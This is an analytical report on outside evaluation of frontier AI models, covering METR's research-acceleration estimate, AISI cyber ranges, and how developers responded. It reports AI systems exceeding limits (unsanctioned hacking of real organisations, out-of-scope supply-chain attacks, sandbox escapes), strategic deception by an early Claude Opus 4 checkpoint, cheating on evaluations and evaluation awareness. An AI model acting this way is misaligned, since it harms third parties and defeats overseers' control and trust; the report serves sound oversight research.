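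These models also help explain why Anthropic's own system cards gave lower figures. The card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, according to thezvi. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7. METR said its figure was higher than the Haiku one because it had included new models that Anthropic had not yet released, Infobae reported. Because the series is short, a few high scores from the newest models at its end can make the trend much steeper.

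The September figure was a minimum, so it doesn't contradict METR's result. METR also had much less to work with in September, after ten business days with one model, than in November, after 11 weeks of research into the whole company.

### Why METR attributes most of it to AI

METR estimated that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It called this estimate very uncertain, and Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) rightly reported it as the share that "could be due" to AI.

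METR reached the estimate partly by ruling out other causes. It was confident that Anthropic had not started increasing its training compute (the computing power used to train models) faster. By Rodriguez's account, a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted. The timing also fits, since progress sped up around the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. METR accepted that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

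Staff described AI mainly as an assistant. One researcher told METR that the company had found promising lines of work because people could give Claude ten ideas at once and see which succeeded. AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of training without human help, but researchers reported early signs that this might change soon.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier when using Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought, and because employees finishing their own tasks 12 times as fast doesn't necessarily speed up the company's progress by the same amount. This was consistent with METR's criticism of Anthropic's survey in May, even though the new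 answers supported METR's own conclusion.

The case for the 80% figure is reasonable but indirect. Ruling out the known alternatives doesn't exclude a cause that METR didn't consider, or several smaller causes combined. A trial in which some teams worked without the latest models would be more convincing, although Anthropic would have little reason to slow those teams down. The redactions also prevent outsiders from checking most of the reasoning behind the figure.

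METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to thezvi, so wishful thinking probably doesn't explain the result. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, later said he had been seriously wrong.

### Doubts about the 1.9 figure

METR itself gave reasons why the figure could be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and messier work may not have sped up as much. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. But the figure could understate future progress if Anthropic automates more of its research.

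The philosopher Toby Ord read the scores differently. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually produce a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, he found that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR had based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, which Anthropic had redacted. METR said the redacted evidence had made it take the finding more seriously.

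Shlegeris's reply is fair to METR, but it gives outsiders no way to decide between the two readings. Future scores might give them one. If Mythos was a one-off jump, later models should improve at roughly the old pace from its higher starting point. If research itself has become faster, scores should keep rising at the steeper rate. The three later models METR had to look at cover only a few months.

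METR tried different statistical methods, changed the set of benchmarks and left out some of the models. According to Rodriguez, nearly every version still gave a figure close to two. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on one unusual model or test, but the objection remains that all the benchmarks may favour the kind of task on which AI has improved fastest.

The speed-up also looks smaller when Anthropic's models are compared with competitors' models instead of its own earlier ones. METR suggested that Anthropic might have been catching up, or that it had tuned its models to the tests less than its competitors had. If Anthropic was catching up, part of its progress may have come from adopting methods that others had already discovered. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, examined public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's result but ended up convinced by it.

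METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But it was not confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information.

### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argued that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it. Cotra works for METR, but she was giving her own opinion, and she did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.

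By her summary of the policy that took effect in July 2026, the threshold has two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects that overall capabilities are advancing "twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate" from before AI contributed much to AI research.
- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating that research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Under these conditions, the doubling applies to total progress. AI has to be a plausible cause of the acceleration, but it needn't account for the full doubling. METR's figures differ for total and AI-caused progress. A speed-up of 1.9 means that progress is 0.9 above its old rate of 1. If AI accounts for 80% of that increase, it adds 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7. For AI alone to double the rate, total progress would have to be 2.25 times as fast as before.

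| Speed-up | What it describes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 or more | Estimate in the Claude Opus 5.5 system card | thezvi |
| About 1.7 | Estimate in the Claude Haiku 5.5 system card, without the newest internal models | Infobae |
| 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | Total growth in benchmark scores since October 2025 | thezvi |
| About 1.7 | The part of that 1.9 due to AI, if AI's share is 80% | Calculation above |
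| 1.97 | METR's result from Anthropic's private numbers | Rodriguez |
| About 1.4 | Ord's estimate after allowing for a jump at Mythos | Rodriguez |

The threshold's name could suggest the stricter interpretation, that AI alone has to double the rate. This also fits Anthropic's statement in August that its work was not going twice as fast as it would without AI. On METR's central estimates, Anthropic would then still be below the threshold. But if Cotra has summarised the policy correctly, the relevant figure is total progress, which is too close to two for the measurement to show which side of the threshold Anthropic is on.

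METR also used the rate from March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline, whereas the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. METR says progress may have been unusually slow in those years. If so, an earlier period might set a higher baseline, and the speed-up would be less than 1.9. But if AI was already helping noticeably by 2025, the baseline includes some of its effect, and the speed-up would be larger.

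The words "observes or expects" and "plausibly" in the policy support Cotra's conclusion. Anthropic doesn't need proof that the rate of progress has already doubled if it expects its next models to double it. The measured speed-up is about 1.9, there is no known bottleneck, and AI is the most likely main cause, so it would be hard for Anthropic to claim that it did not expect this. Cotra's conclusion is a reasonable reading of the policy, although METR's public data do not prove that the rate has doubled.

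Cotra also estimated how much AI must be helping researchers if AI caused the speed-up in progress. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to arrive more than twice as fast for total progress to double. For example, if each source used to provide half of the progress, methods would have to improve three times as fast, raising their contribution from 0.5 to 1.5 and the total from 1 to 2. Cotra estimated 2.5 to 3 times, which she widened to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

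Finding better methods takes computing power for experiments as well as researchers' labour. Cotra used a simple economic model in which labour and experiments matter equally, so finding methods twice as fast takes four times as much labour, and three times as fast takes nine times as much. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she raised her estimate of the current gain in labour to about tenfold.

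Cotra noted that her estimate was close to the 12-fold gain Anthropic's staff had reported. She called the estimate very uncertain, and METR gave the staff polls little weight, so the agreement may be a coincidence. By the same calculation, anyone who doubts that AI has multiplied the useful work of Anthropic's researchers by ten has some reason to doubt that AI caused most of a doubling in progress.

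### What Anthropic has said since

Anthropic has made its clearest statements about the threshold in documents for investors. Cotra noted that, in the week METR published its findings, the company said in a filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic added in the filing that it was still evaluating the data and had not identified any current model as having crossed the threshold. Anthropic also admitted that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration immediately and might fail to do so again, which supports METR's criticism of the August report.

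In the same filing, Anthropic said that it did not currently expect to be able to safely let Claude design and build new frontier models without meaningful human oversight. It was considering changes to its policy to preserve human control.

In a 5 November statement reprinted by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for carrying out the policy, said Anthropic's promised analysis would appear "in the coming weeks". He said it would cover where Anthropic stood in relation to the policy and new safety and security measures.

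According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model, on 9 November. The next day it set a price range for a share sale worth up to $64.4 billion.

Rodriguez reported that Anthropic went further in a later filing, stating that it had crossed the threshold. She said it based this on both the current pace of progress and what it expected from its next models. If her account is right, Anthropic reached the same conclusion as Cotra, and did so without first showing the public the evidence that METR had wanted to publish.

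Anthropic had planned to make its models much harder to steal, and to be closely monitoring AI development inside the company, by the time it reached the threshold. When Rodriguez published her account, Anthropic had said that it was evaluating the implications but not what it would do next.

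## How government test results are produced and read

METR could challenge Anthropic's August report only because Anthropic had shown it private data. Government institutes also depend on developers' cooperation, but they can draw on secret government information too. The British AI Security Institute (AISI) explained in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) that working out how a model could lead to serious harm often takes highly sensitive information about attackers and their methods. A state can share this information with its own evaluators, but a nonprofit would struggle to get it.

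### What a state evaluator can and cannot do

The British institute can also call on other parts of government. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on defending themselves against hackers, helped review the design of the institute's hardest cyber test of 2026. Public money pays for the work, so the institute doesn't need donations or fees from developers.

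In 2024 AISI described a three-stage testing process. Automated tests take a few days. If they show a worrying jump in ability, staff spend a week or two testing the model by hand. The last stage takes several weeks and involves outside experts and sometimes studies with human participants. AISI adopted the stages partly to cope with tight deadlines, particularly before a release, and described them as an ideal it was still working towards. It also wrote that the science was too immature for an evaluation to certify a model as safe.

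The institutes can't require developers to give them access to a model. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes its agreements with both governments as voluntary. Developers have a good reason to keep such agreements going, because they get expert security testing from a government. In July 2025 the American centre found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The centre's staff first thought that nobody could exploit them, then combined them with another weakness into an attack that worked about half the time.

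Political direction is harder to manage and can come from another country's government. The Trump administration once asked American developers not to give the British institute new models before release. It withdrew the request in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which relayed a Reuters account of a Telegraph report. The institute had no legal right to those models, so it could have lost much of its early access even if no developer or British minister wanted that.

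### The American centre's agreements

Five American developers had agreements with the American centre by May 2026. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed that month. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in 2024 and renegotiated their terms to fit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (Tom's Hardware).

Under its earlier name, CAISI, the centre announced what the agreements allow:

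- Besides testing models before and after release, it can do other research on them.
- Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards.
- Staff from other parts of government may take part, and the tests can take place in classified settings.

The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on models not yet released. The agreements also keep the government informed about international competition in AI. The announcement refers to "voluntary product improvements" and does not mention any power to delay a release.

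These terms give the centre better access than most nonprofits get, but it has been a weak institution. In May it had no permanent basis in law, although some lawmakers had drafted bills to give it one. Its director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days. The Washington Post reported that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, where he had worked. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) says that his successor resigned within months and that the head of NIST now also runs the centre. In August Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its evaluations. By then OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

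The government may still be learning a great deal from tests it doesn't publish, but outsiders can't check those tests or tell whether officials softened a finding. The British institute publishes much more, so its results are a better guide to what a government test can establish.

### Three successes in ten

AISI tests hacking ability in two ways. In short challenges, a model has to find and exploit a single weakness. In a cyber range, a simulated computer network, it has to link many steps into a complete attack. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. The full attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

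In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. In May a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished the same range in 6 of 10 attempts and solved a second range, an industrial control system called Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* quotes these figures from the institute's post.

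Ten attempts can prove an ability but are too few to show how often a model will succeed. If the attempts are independent, the standard exact method gives these ranges for the true success rate:

| Range | Model | Runs completed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
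| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

The first two intervals overlap so much that the range alone can't show that the later checkpoint was better. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, chance would produce a gap of three or more about 37% of the time. Cooling Tower strengthens the case for real improvement, because the April version had failed to complete it. But AISI noted that the April version had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure revealed little about its skill with industrial systems.

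OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shows how much these counts can change. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives its score on The Last Ones as 2 of 10, from AISI's April report. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* gives 3 of 10, from the May report. The later score matches Mythos Preview's original one, though AISI had first placed GPT-5.5 just behind Mythos Preview. On the hardest short challenges, GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead, at 71.4% against 68.6%. A ranking of the two models based on these figures would mostly reflect noise.

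The average number of steps is more informative than the count of complete successes because it also uses the failed runs. But averages are harder to compare across models, since AISI ran some older models fewer times or with a smaller computing budget. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to do better with a higher limit.

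How much the success rate matters depends on who is attacking. Someone who could make five independent attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once if the true rate were 30%, and about a 30% chance if it were 7%. But a real company might notice the first failure and shut the attacker out. The Last Ones had no active defenders and lacked defensive software that companies often have, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

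AISI's conclusion in April was correspondingly narrow. It judged Mythos Preview "at least capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone had gained access to the network. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. The Decoder ran its account under a heading that the model "can autonomously hack corporate networks", which omits all of those conditions, though the text below gave the 3-in-10 result. In May The Decoder reported that the newer checkpoint had cleared all of the agency's attack simulations. That was accurate, but there were only two simulations, and the model failed most of its attempts at one of them.

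### A harder range, solved at once

AISI had said in April that it would need ranges with proper defences to tell the best models apart. It spent five months building one, called Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. The range simulates a firm doing sensitive commercial research and has much stronger protections than The Last Ones. The designers did not build in a route through it, so a model had to find its own.

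On 1 December AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A technical fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. These results leave much less doubt than the spring results did, because the lower end of the 95% interval for the success rate is above 70% for both Astra models.

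A configuration error in the range gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they had no passwords. The results therefore show what the models can do once inside a hardened network, but provide little evidence of whether they could have got in. AISI plans to correct the error and test both starting positions.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other ways the range differed from a real company. Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers but no security team to respond to an attack. AISI had turned off one set of Windows protections because they did not work well inside the simulation. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. The models also had a single, narrow goal.

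AISI nevertheless wrote that readers should treat the findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. This is true of the models' ability, which a better harness, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve. But the findings are not a floor for the models' chances against a real company, because the missing security team and the favourable start both made Zero Energy easier. The phrase is likely to be repeated more widely than the list of caveats, and a reader could easily apply it to the models' chances against a real company as well as their ability.

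Press accounts mostly reported the speed. Engadget's headline, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, described the model's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Engadget gave both figures but wrote that the model "broke in", and did not mention the configuration error. The median cost is the more important number because very few organisations could hire a team of experts to attack them for $168, and an attacker with the same model could afford to try many targets.

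The NCSC's interpretation was more careful than most of the coverage. Peter Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer, called the result a significant step up. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks without human help, given the weak security his agency commonly sees. But he did not regard the test as proof that AI could reliably defeat any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He based his conclusion on the test and on the NCSC's knowledge of real networks, which most evaluators lack.

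AISI is so far the main source of evidence for its own findings. Other models have since completed The Last Ones, which confirms that a capable model can solve it, but AISI ran those tests too. The Decoder reported that the security company XBOW had confirmed Mythos's strength at analysing source code, a related skill. That supports the general claim about Mythos more than any particular success rate. AISI also needs to rule out false successes, since its staff reported in July that they had found cheating in all of their cyber capability evaluations.

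### What a test without safeguards measures

AISI tested the Astra models without the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public versions. OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version, that the released model had stricter protections against dangerous requests, and that customers needed extra vetting for wider access. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports OpenAI's reply in Turkish.

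OpenAI's reply is relevant to what an ordinary customer could do with the model today, but AISI was measuring what the model could do if its protections failed or were absent. AISI's results matter if someone steals the model or bypasses its safeguards, and for customers whom the developer trusts with full access. They are also an early indication of what models with downloadable weights may soon be able to do. Users can remove any protection from such models, which Haigh expected to match Astra's cyber ability during 2027.

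A test with the safeguards on instead measures how much effort it takes to defeat them, and the result depends on how skilled the evaluator's attackers are. In February 2026 AISI described an automated technique that could get past the best-defended systems with attacks that worked across many kinds of request. A developer that cites its safeguards in reply to a worrying capability test result therefore needs separate evidence that they hold. The two results would give a fair picture of the risk only when taken together.

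Removing the safeguards also makes the test more dangerous. In July AISI ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with live internet access and the classifiers off. The agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, Axios reported in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Mythos 5 took most of them, and OpenAI counted two by its own model.

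AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it tests under deliberately permissive conditions to find out what models can do, including whether criminals could misuse them. Real attackers have the internet, so a test without it can understate a model's ability. The programmer Simon Willison called the result "entirely unsurprising" because he thought it was reckless to combine open internet access with disabled classifiers. His criticism is fair, particularly as AISI had not explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use the internet. The institute kept the internet off for Zero Energy.

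### Astra's unrequested attacks

The July incident raised the question of how often a model would attack something nobody had told it to attack, which capability tests don't measure. AISI studied this in a simulation before GPT-6 Astra's release. It gave the model a security test and watched whether the model went beyond the systems it had permission to attack. AISI again turned off OpenAI's cyber classifiers.

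Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. The first two percentages would fit 14 and 3 successes in 48 runs each. If those were the counts, a difference this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

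The headline's "despite being told not to" best describes a second version of the test. After seeing the first results, AISI rewrote the instructions to make clear that only certain local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated outside targets. Across the runs, it often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. The older models never asked, so Astra was more cautious than they were in this respect. An employer who gave a person such a vague answer would share the blame for what followed.

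Part of the rise may also reflect greater skill, because a weaker model might try the same attack and fail, and a count of completed attacks would omit the failed attempt. Skill can't be the whole explanation, because AISI reported that Astra was also more active in the steps leading up to an attack, such as creating fake identities to deceive developers.

OpenAI had claimed nearly the opposite before AISI published on 28 September. Its safety overview for Astra stated that the model was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites a simulation of 54,218 tasks in which Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour and Sol 73. Socket, which sells protection against malicious code, accepted that Astra had behaved better in those settings but not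 that it would respect limits everywhere.

Both findings can be true. Astra may misbehave less in routine tasks, where it received about one serious flag per 1,600 across tens of thousands of tasks, and more when it has a strong incentive to cheat. OpenAI had come close to acknowledging this on 9 September, when it added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. A company deploying Astra for office work can take some comfort from OpenAI's evidence, but one that plans to use it for security testing should give more weight to AISI's.

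AISI said the main limitation of its results was a form of evaluation awareness: Astra may have detected signs that its environment was simulated. Such signs are hard to remove. In April, an agent that AISI had put in a sealed environment on its research platform worked out the institute's name and a staff member's identity. Awareness could have made Astra attack more readily if it inferred that no one would be hurt, or less readily if it inferred that someone was watching. AISI concluded only that it was "possible" the model could attempt such attacks outside a simulation. The July incident makes that conclusion more plausible, because Sol, which attacked far less often in the simulation, had already acted outside its limits on the real internet.

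### American tests of Chinese models

The American centre has evaluated DeepSeek models on its own, and in July 2026 it published a joint assessment with AISI of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The two institutes found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability.

American companies compete with Chinese developers, and the centre's official duties include comparing American systems with those of adversaries. A finding that Chinese models are behind helps American firms to sell their own and supports the government's trade policy. These interests can affect the results without anyone falsifying a score, because the centre chooses which models to test, what to compare them with and which weaknesses to look for. For example, it compared Kimi K3 with the best closed American models, but someone who wants a model to download and run privately would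 also need to know how it compares with American models that can be downloaded.

The defence is that a government has a legitimate interest in knowing what its rivals' models can do, and that Britain, which has less to gain from promoting American companies, shared responsibility for this result. But the two institutes ran a single joint test, so if its design favoured the American models, both would have made the same mistake.

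A separate British study offers better support for the Kimi K3 assessment's finding that the best closed models lead. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months, so the result makes it harder to portray the Chinese developers as far behind. The study covers only hacking, so it can't confirm American findings about a Chinese model's other faults.

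Outsiders can check these evaluations more easily than pre-release evaluations of closed models. They can download the weights of DeepSeek V4-Pro and run the same version for as long as they like, without permission from DeepSeek or either government. To repeat the American tests exactly, they would also need the tasks and settings, which are harder to get because of the centre's decision to stop publishing.

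## What developers do after an evaluator reports

An evaluator can publish an alarming result, but the developer usually decides what happens next. The developer can quote the result and carry on, dispute it, fix a fault, change its safeguards, retrain the model, or hold back the release. The table lists these responses from weakest to strongest.

| Response | Documented case | How far the evaluator's result explains it |
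|---|---|---|
| Quoting the result | Anthropic included METR's summary in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | The summary required no change |
| Disputing it | Anthropic did not declare its threshold for automated research crossed by Claude Mythos 5.2, days after METR found that older models might have crossed it | Anthropic reached a different judgement |
| Repairing a fault | OpenAI improved its risk experiments on gpt-oss-120b | Largely; METR checked the changes |
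| Changing safeguards | Anthropic set new rules for outside cyber tests in August 2026 | Partly; Anthropic had also found incidents of its own |
| Retraining | Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4 further after Apollo Research tested an early checkpoint | Unclear; Anthropic had seen much the same problems |
| Delaying or cancelling a release | No public case found | GPT-6.1 Astra does not count, because OpenAI acted on internal tests |

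### How to judge an evaluator's influence

If a developer acted before it first saw an evaluator's result, the result can't have prompted the action. The relevant date is earlier than publication, because evaluators share drafts before they publish. Action taken after that date may still have another cause, since developers test their own models at the same time and often find the same faults.

A developer's stated reasons are more useful when they link a specific finding to a specific change. A changed document is better evidence than stated reasons if an outsider has read both versions, as METR had when Anthropic revised its risk reports. A retest, in which the same evaluator runs the same test on the new version, is the best check on whether a change worked, but it doesn't show who prompted the change.

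A company's account of how it responded to an evaluation is weak evidence of the evaluator's influence. The company chooses which advice to mention, and it benefits from appearing responsive even if it had already planned the change. Usually only its staff have seen the earlier version of the model or document. They may also be mistaken, because nobody can observe what the company would have done without the evaluator. Admissions that embarrass the company are more credible, since it has less reason to invent them.

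### A disputed threshold

METR, AISI and Frontier Design tested the model underlying Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released both in November 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Readers can learn from a list of testers that outsiders had access, but not whether their findings affected the model or the launch.

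Four days before the release, METR had published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered Anthropic's August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic still did not declare that Mythos 5.2 had crossed it.

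The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, argued that Anthropic could not be confident of this so soon after METR had estimated that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled. Anthropic had some grounds to disagree, because METR's estimate referred to a newer internal model, and the early version of Mythos 5.2 that METR tested was better at AI research than the released one. But thezvi considered the newer model and Mythos 5.2 reasonably close in ability, which weakens that defence.

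Luisa Rodriguez says Anthropic later told investors that it had crossed the threshold. METR's earlier finding supported the same conclusion and may have contributed to Anthropic's, but the reasons Anthropic gave don't show that it did.

### What OpenAI did with METR's advice on gpt-oss

There is an unusually full public record of how OpenAI responded to the reviewers of gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI could not take back the model's weights once it released them, so it first fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology, chemistry and hacking. It wanted to see whether an attacker could bring the model to the "High" level in OpenAI's safety policy.

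METR and other outside reviewers read an early draft of OpenAI's paper on the method, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial run on another model. METR (2025) then made 17 recommendations and rated six of them high-urgency. OpenAI had limited the review to steps it could take within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can spot errors in laboratory procedures. Of four biology tests, it was the only one on which OpenAI's earlier o3 model had not beaten experts, so a model's score on it could decide whether OpenAI classed the model as High.

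The table combines METR's account of its six high-urgency recommendations with the refusals that OpenAI published in the model card. OpenAI pooled the advice from all its reviewers and did not say who made each suggestion.

| Recommendation | Reviewer | Outcome | OpenAI's action or reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run more checks on the reliability of ProtocolQA | METR | Adopted | Fixed faults that had inflated scores and reran all the models |
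| Fine-tune on biology data more like ProtocolQA | METR | Adopted | Added laboratory protocols containing deliberate errors |
| Show how biology and cyber scores rise with more computing at test time | METR | Adopted | Published plots |
| State what computing power, skill and data a poorly resourced attacker would have | METR | Adopted | Defined the attacker in its paper |
| Separate refusals from inability | METR | Adopted | Published results for a version trained only not to refuse |
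| Set out clear criteria for "High" | METR | Partly adopted | Called the decision holistic and kept its internal thresholds private |
| Use a harness that picks the best of several attempts in every test | Not named | Declined | Had partly tried this elsewhere and expected little gain |
| Drop ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real laboratory work imperfectly | Not named | Declined | Considered it a unique safety signal |
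| Test whether an open model could fill the gaps left by closed models' refusals | Not named | Declined | Closed models rarely refused the harmless substitute tasks, so the result would reveal little |

OpenAI stated that it had adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, but METR counted eight. The difference may come from the request to clarify the criteria for "High", which OpenAI listed as done and METR counted as only partly met. OpenAI also wrote that it had added the recommended plots for both biology and cyber tests. METR found them for one test but still counted the recommendation as implemented.

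METR counted nine recommendations that OpenAI did not fully implement, including four of the six for additional tests. OpenAI told METR why it declined recommendations, but its public list explains only three refusals across all reviewers. Someone who read only the model card would probably think OpenAI had followed more of the advice than it did.

There is good evidence that METR improved the experiments. It advised OpenAI before the experiments were run on gpt-oss-120b, and later compared the published paper with its recommendations. There is no similar evidence that the advice affected OpenAI's decision to release the weights. Because OpenAI kept its thresholds private, outsiders can't tell how close the improved experiments came to changing that decision.

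OpenAI also asked for the removal of some evidence of METR's influence. METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review. The review's discussion of the request for clear criteria originally mentioned differences between the published paper and an earlier draft. OpenAI treats drafts as confidential, so it asked METR to delete this. METR wrote that its conclusions stayed the same, but the deletion left readers unable to compare the two versions on the one high-urgency request that OpenAI had not fully met.

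### New safeguards after two sets of cyber incidents

Anthropic had two reasons to tighten its safeguards in August 2026. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during cyber tests built by an outside partner. On 4 August AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions during its July tests. This happened in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

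Anthropic announced its changes on 31 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company blamed poor operational security and two faults in its models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It assigned 150 product engineers to work mainly on security and introduced new rules for outside testers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. It also lifted its pause on external cyber tests of unreleased models.

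These changes can't be attributed entirely to AISI's report, because Anthropic already knew about three incidents of its own. But AISI added evidence that Anthropic lacked. In the earlier incidents, the partner's tests had reached the internet by mistake, so Anthropic could treat them mainly as a failure of isolation. AISI had deliberately connected the model to the internet, which made it harder to blame the set-up alone.

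Anthropic's later results suggest a large improvement. Help Net Security reported that Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox (a sealed test environment) that it had deliberately weakened, and that the model could solve most of them only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, and the 5.2 models voiced suspicion that they were being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model.

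A retest by AISI would be more convincing. If the rate of misbehaviour in its test were still 9 in 43, the chance of 20 runs without misbehaviour would be less than 1%. But AISI no longer gives models internet access as standard in its cyber tests, so it would probably have to use a simulation, and the model might recognise the simulation.

### Apollo's advice against deploying Claude Opus 4

Anthropic hired Apollo Research in 2025 to test an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage and deception. Apollo found that the checkpoint used strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. The checkpoint tried to write self-spreading malicious programs, fabricate legal documents and leave hidden notes for future copies of itself. It sometimes kept up a deception when Apollo questioned it.

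Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice, and that the model was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe by scheming. It still advised against "deploying this model either internally or externally", and Anthropic printed that advice in the system card.

Fortune (2025) reported the advice just after the launch and noted that critics had recently faulted Google and OpenAI for late or missing model cards. Anthropic had little commercial reason to publish such a damaging judgement, so this part of its account is more credible.

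Anthropic called the increase in such behaviour over its previous model highly concerning, but it had reservations about the tests. Most of Apollo's instructions told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and artificial details, such as a business named "SocialMedia Co.", made the real risk hard to judge. Anthropic thought the results were largely, though not entirely, due to a known fault: the checkpoint was far too willing to obey harmful system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a model before customers use it.

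While investigating that fault, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It restored the data and changed its training in other ways, because it did not think the omission was the only cause. In one of its tests, system prompts asked the model to help sell sham medical products. Early versions complied almost every time, but the final model complied much less often, in line with previous Claude models.

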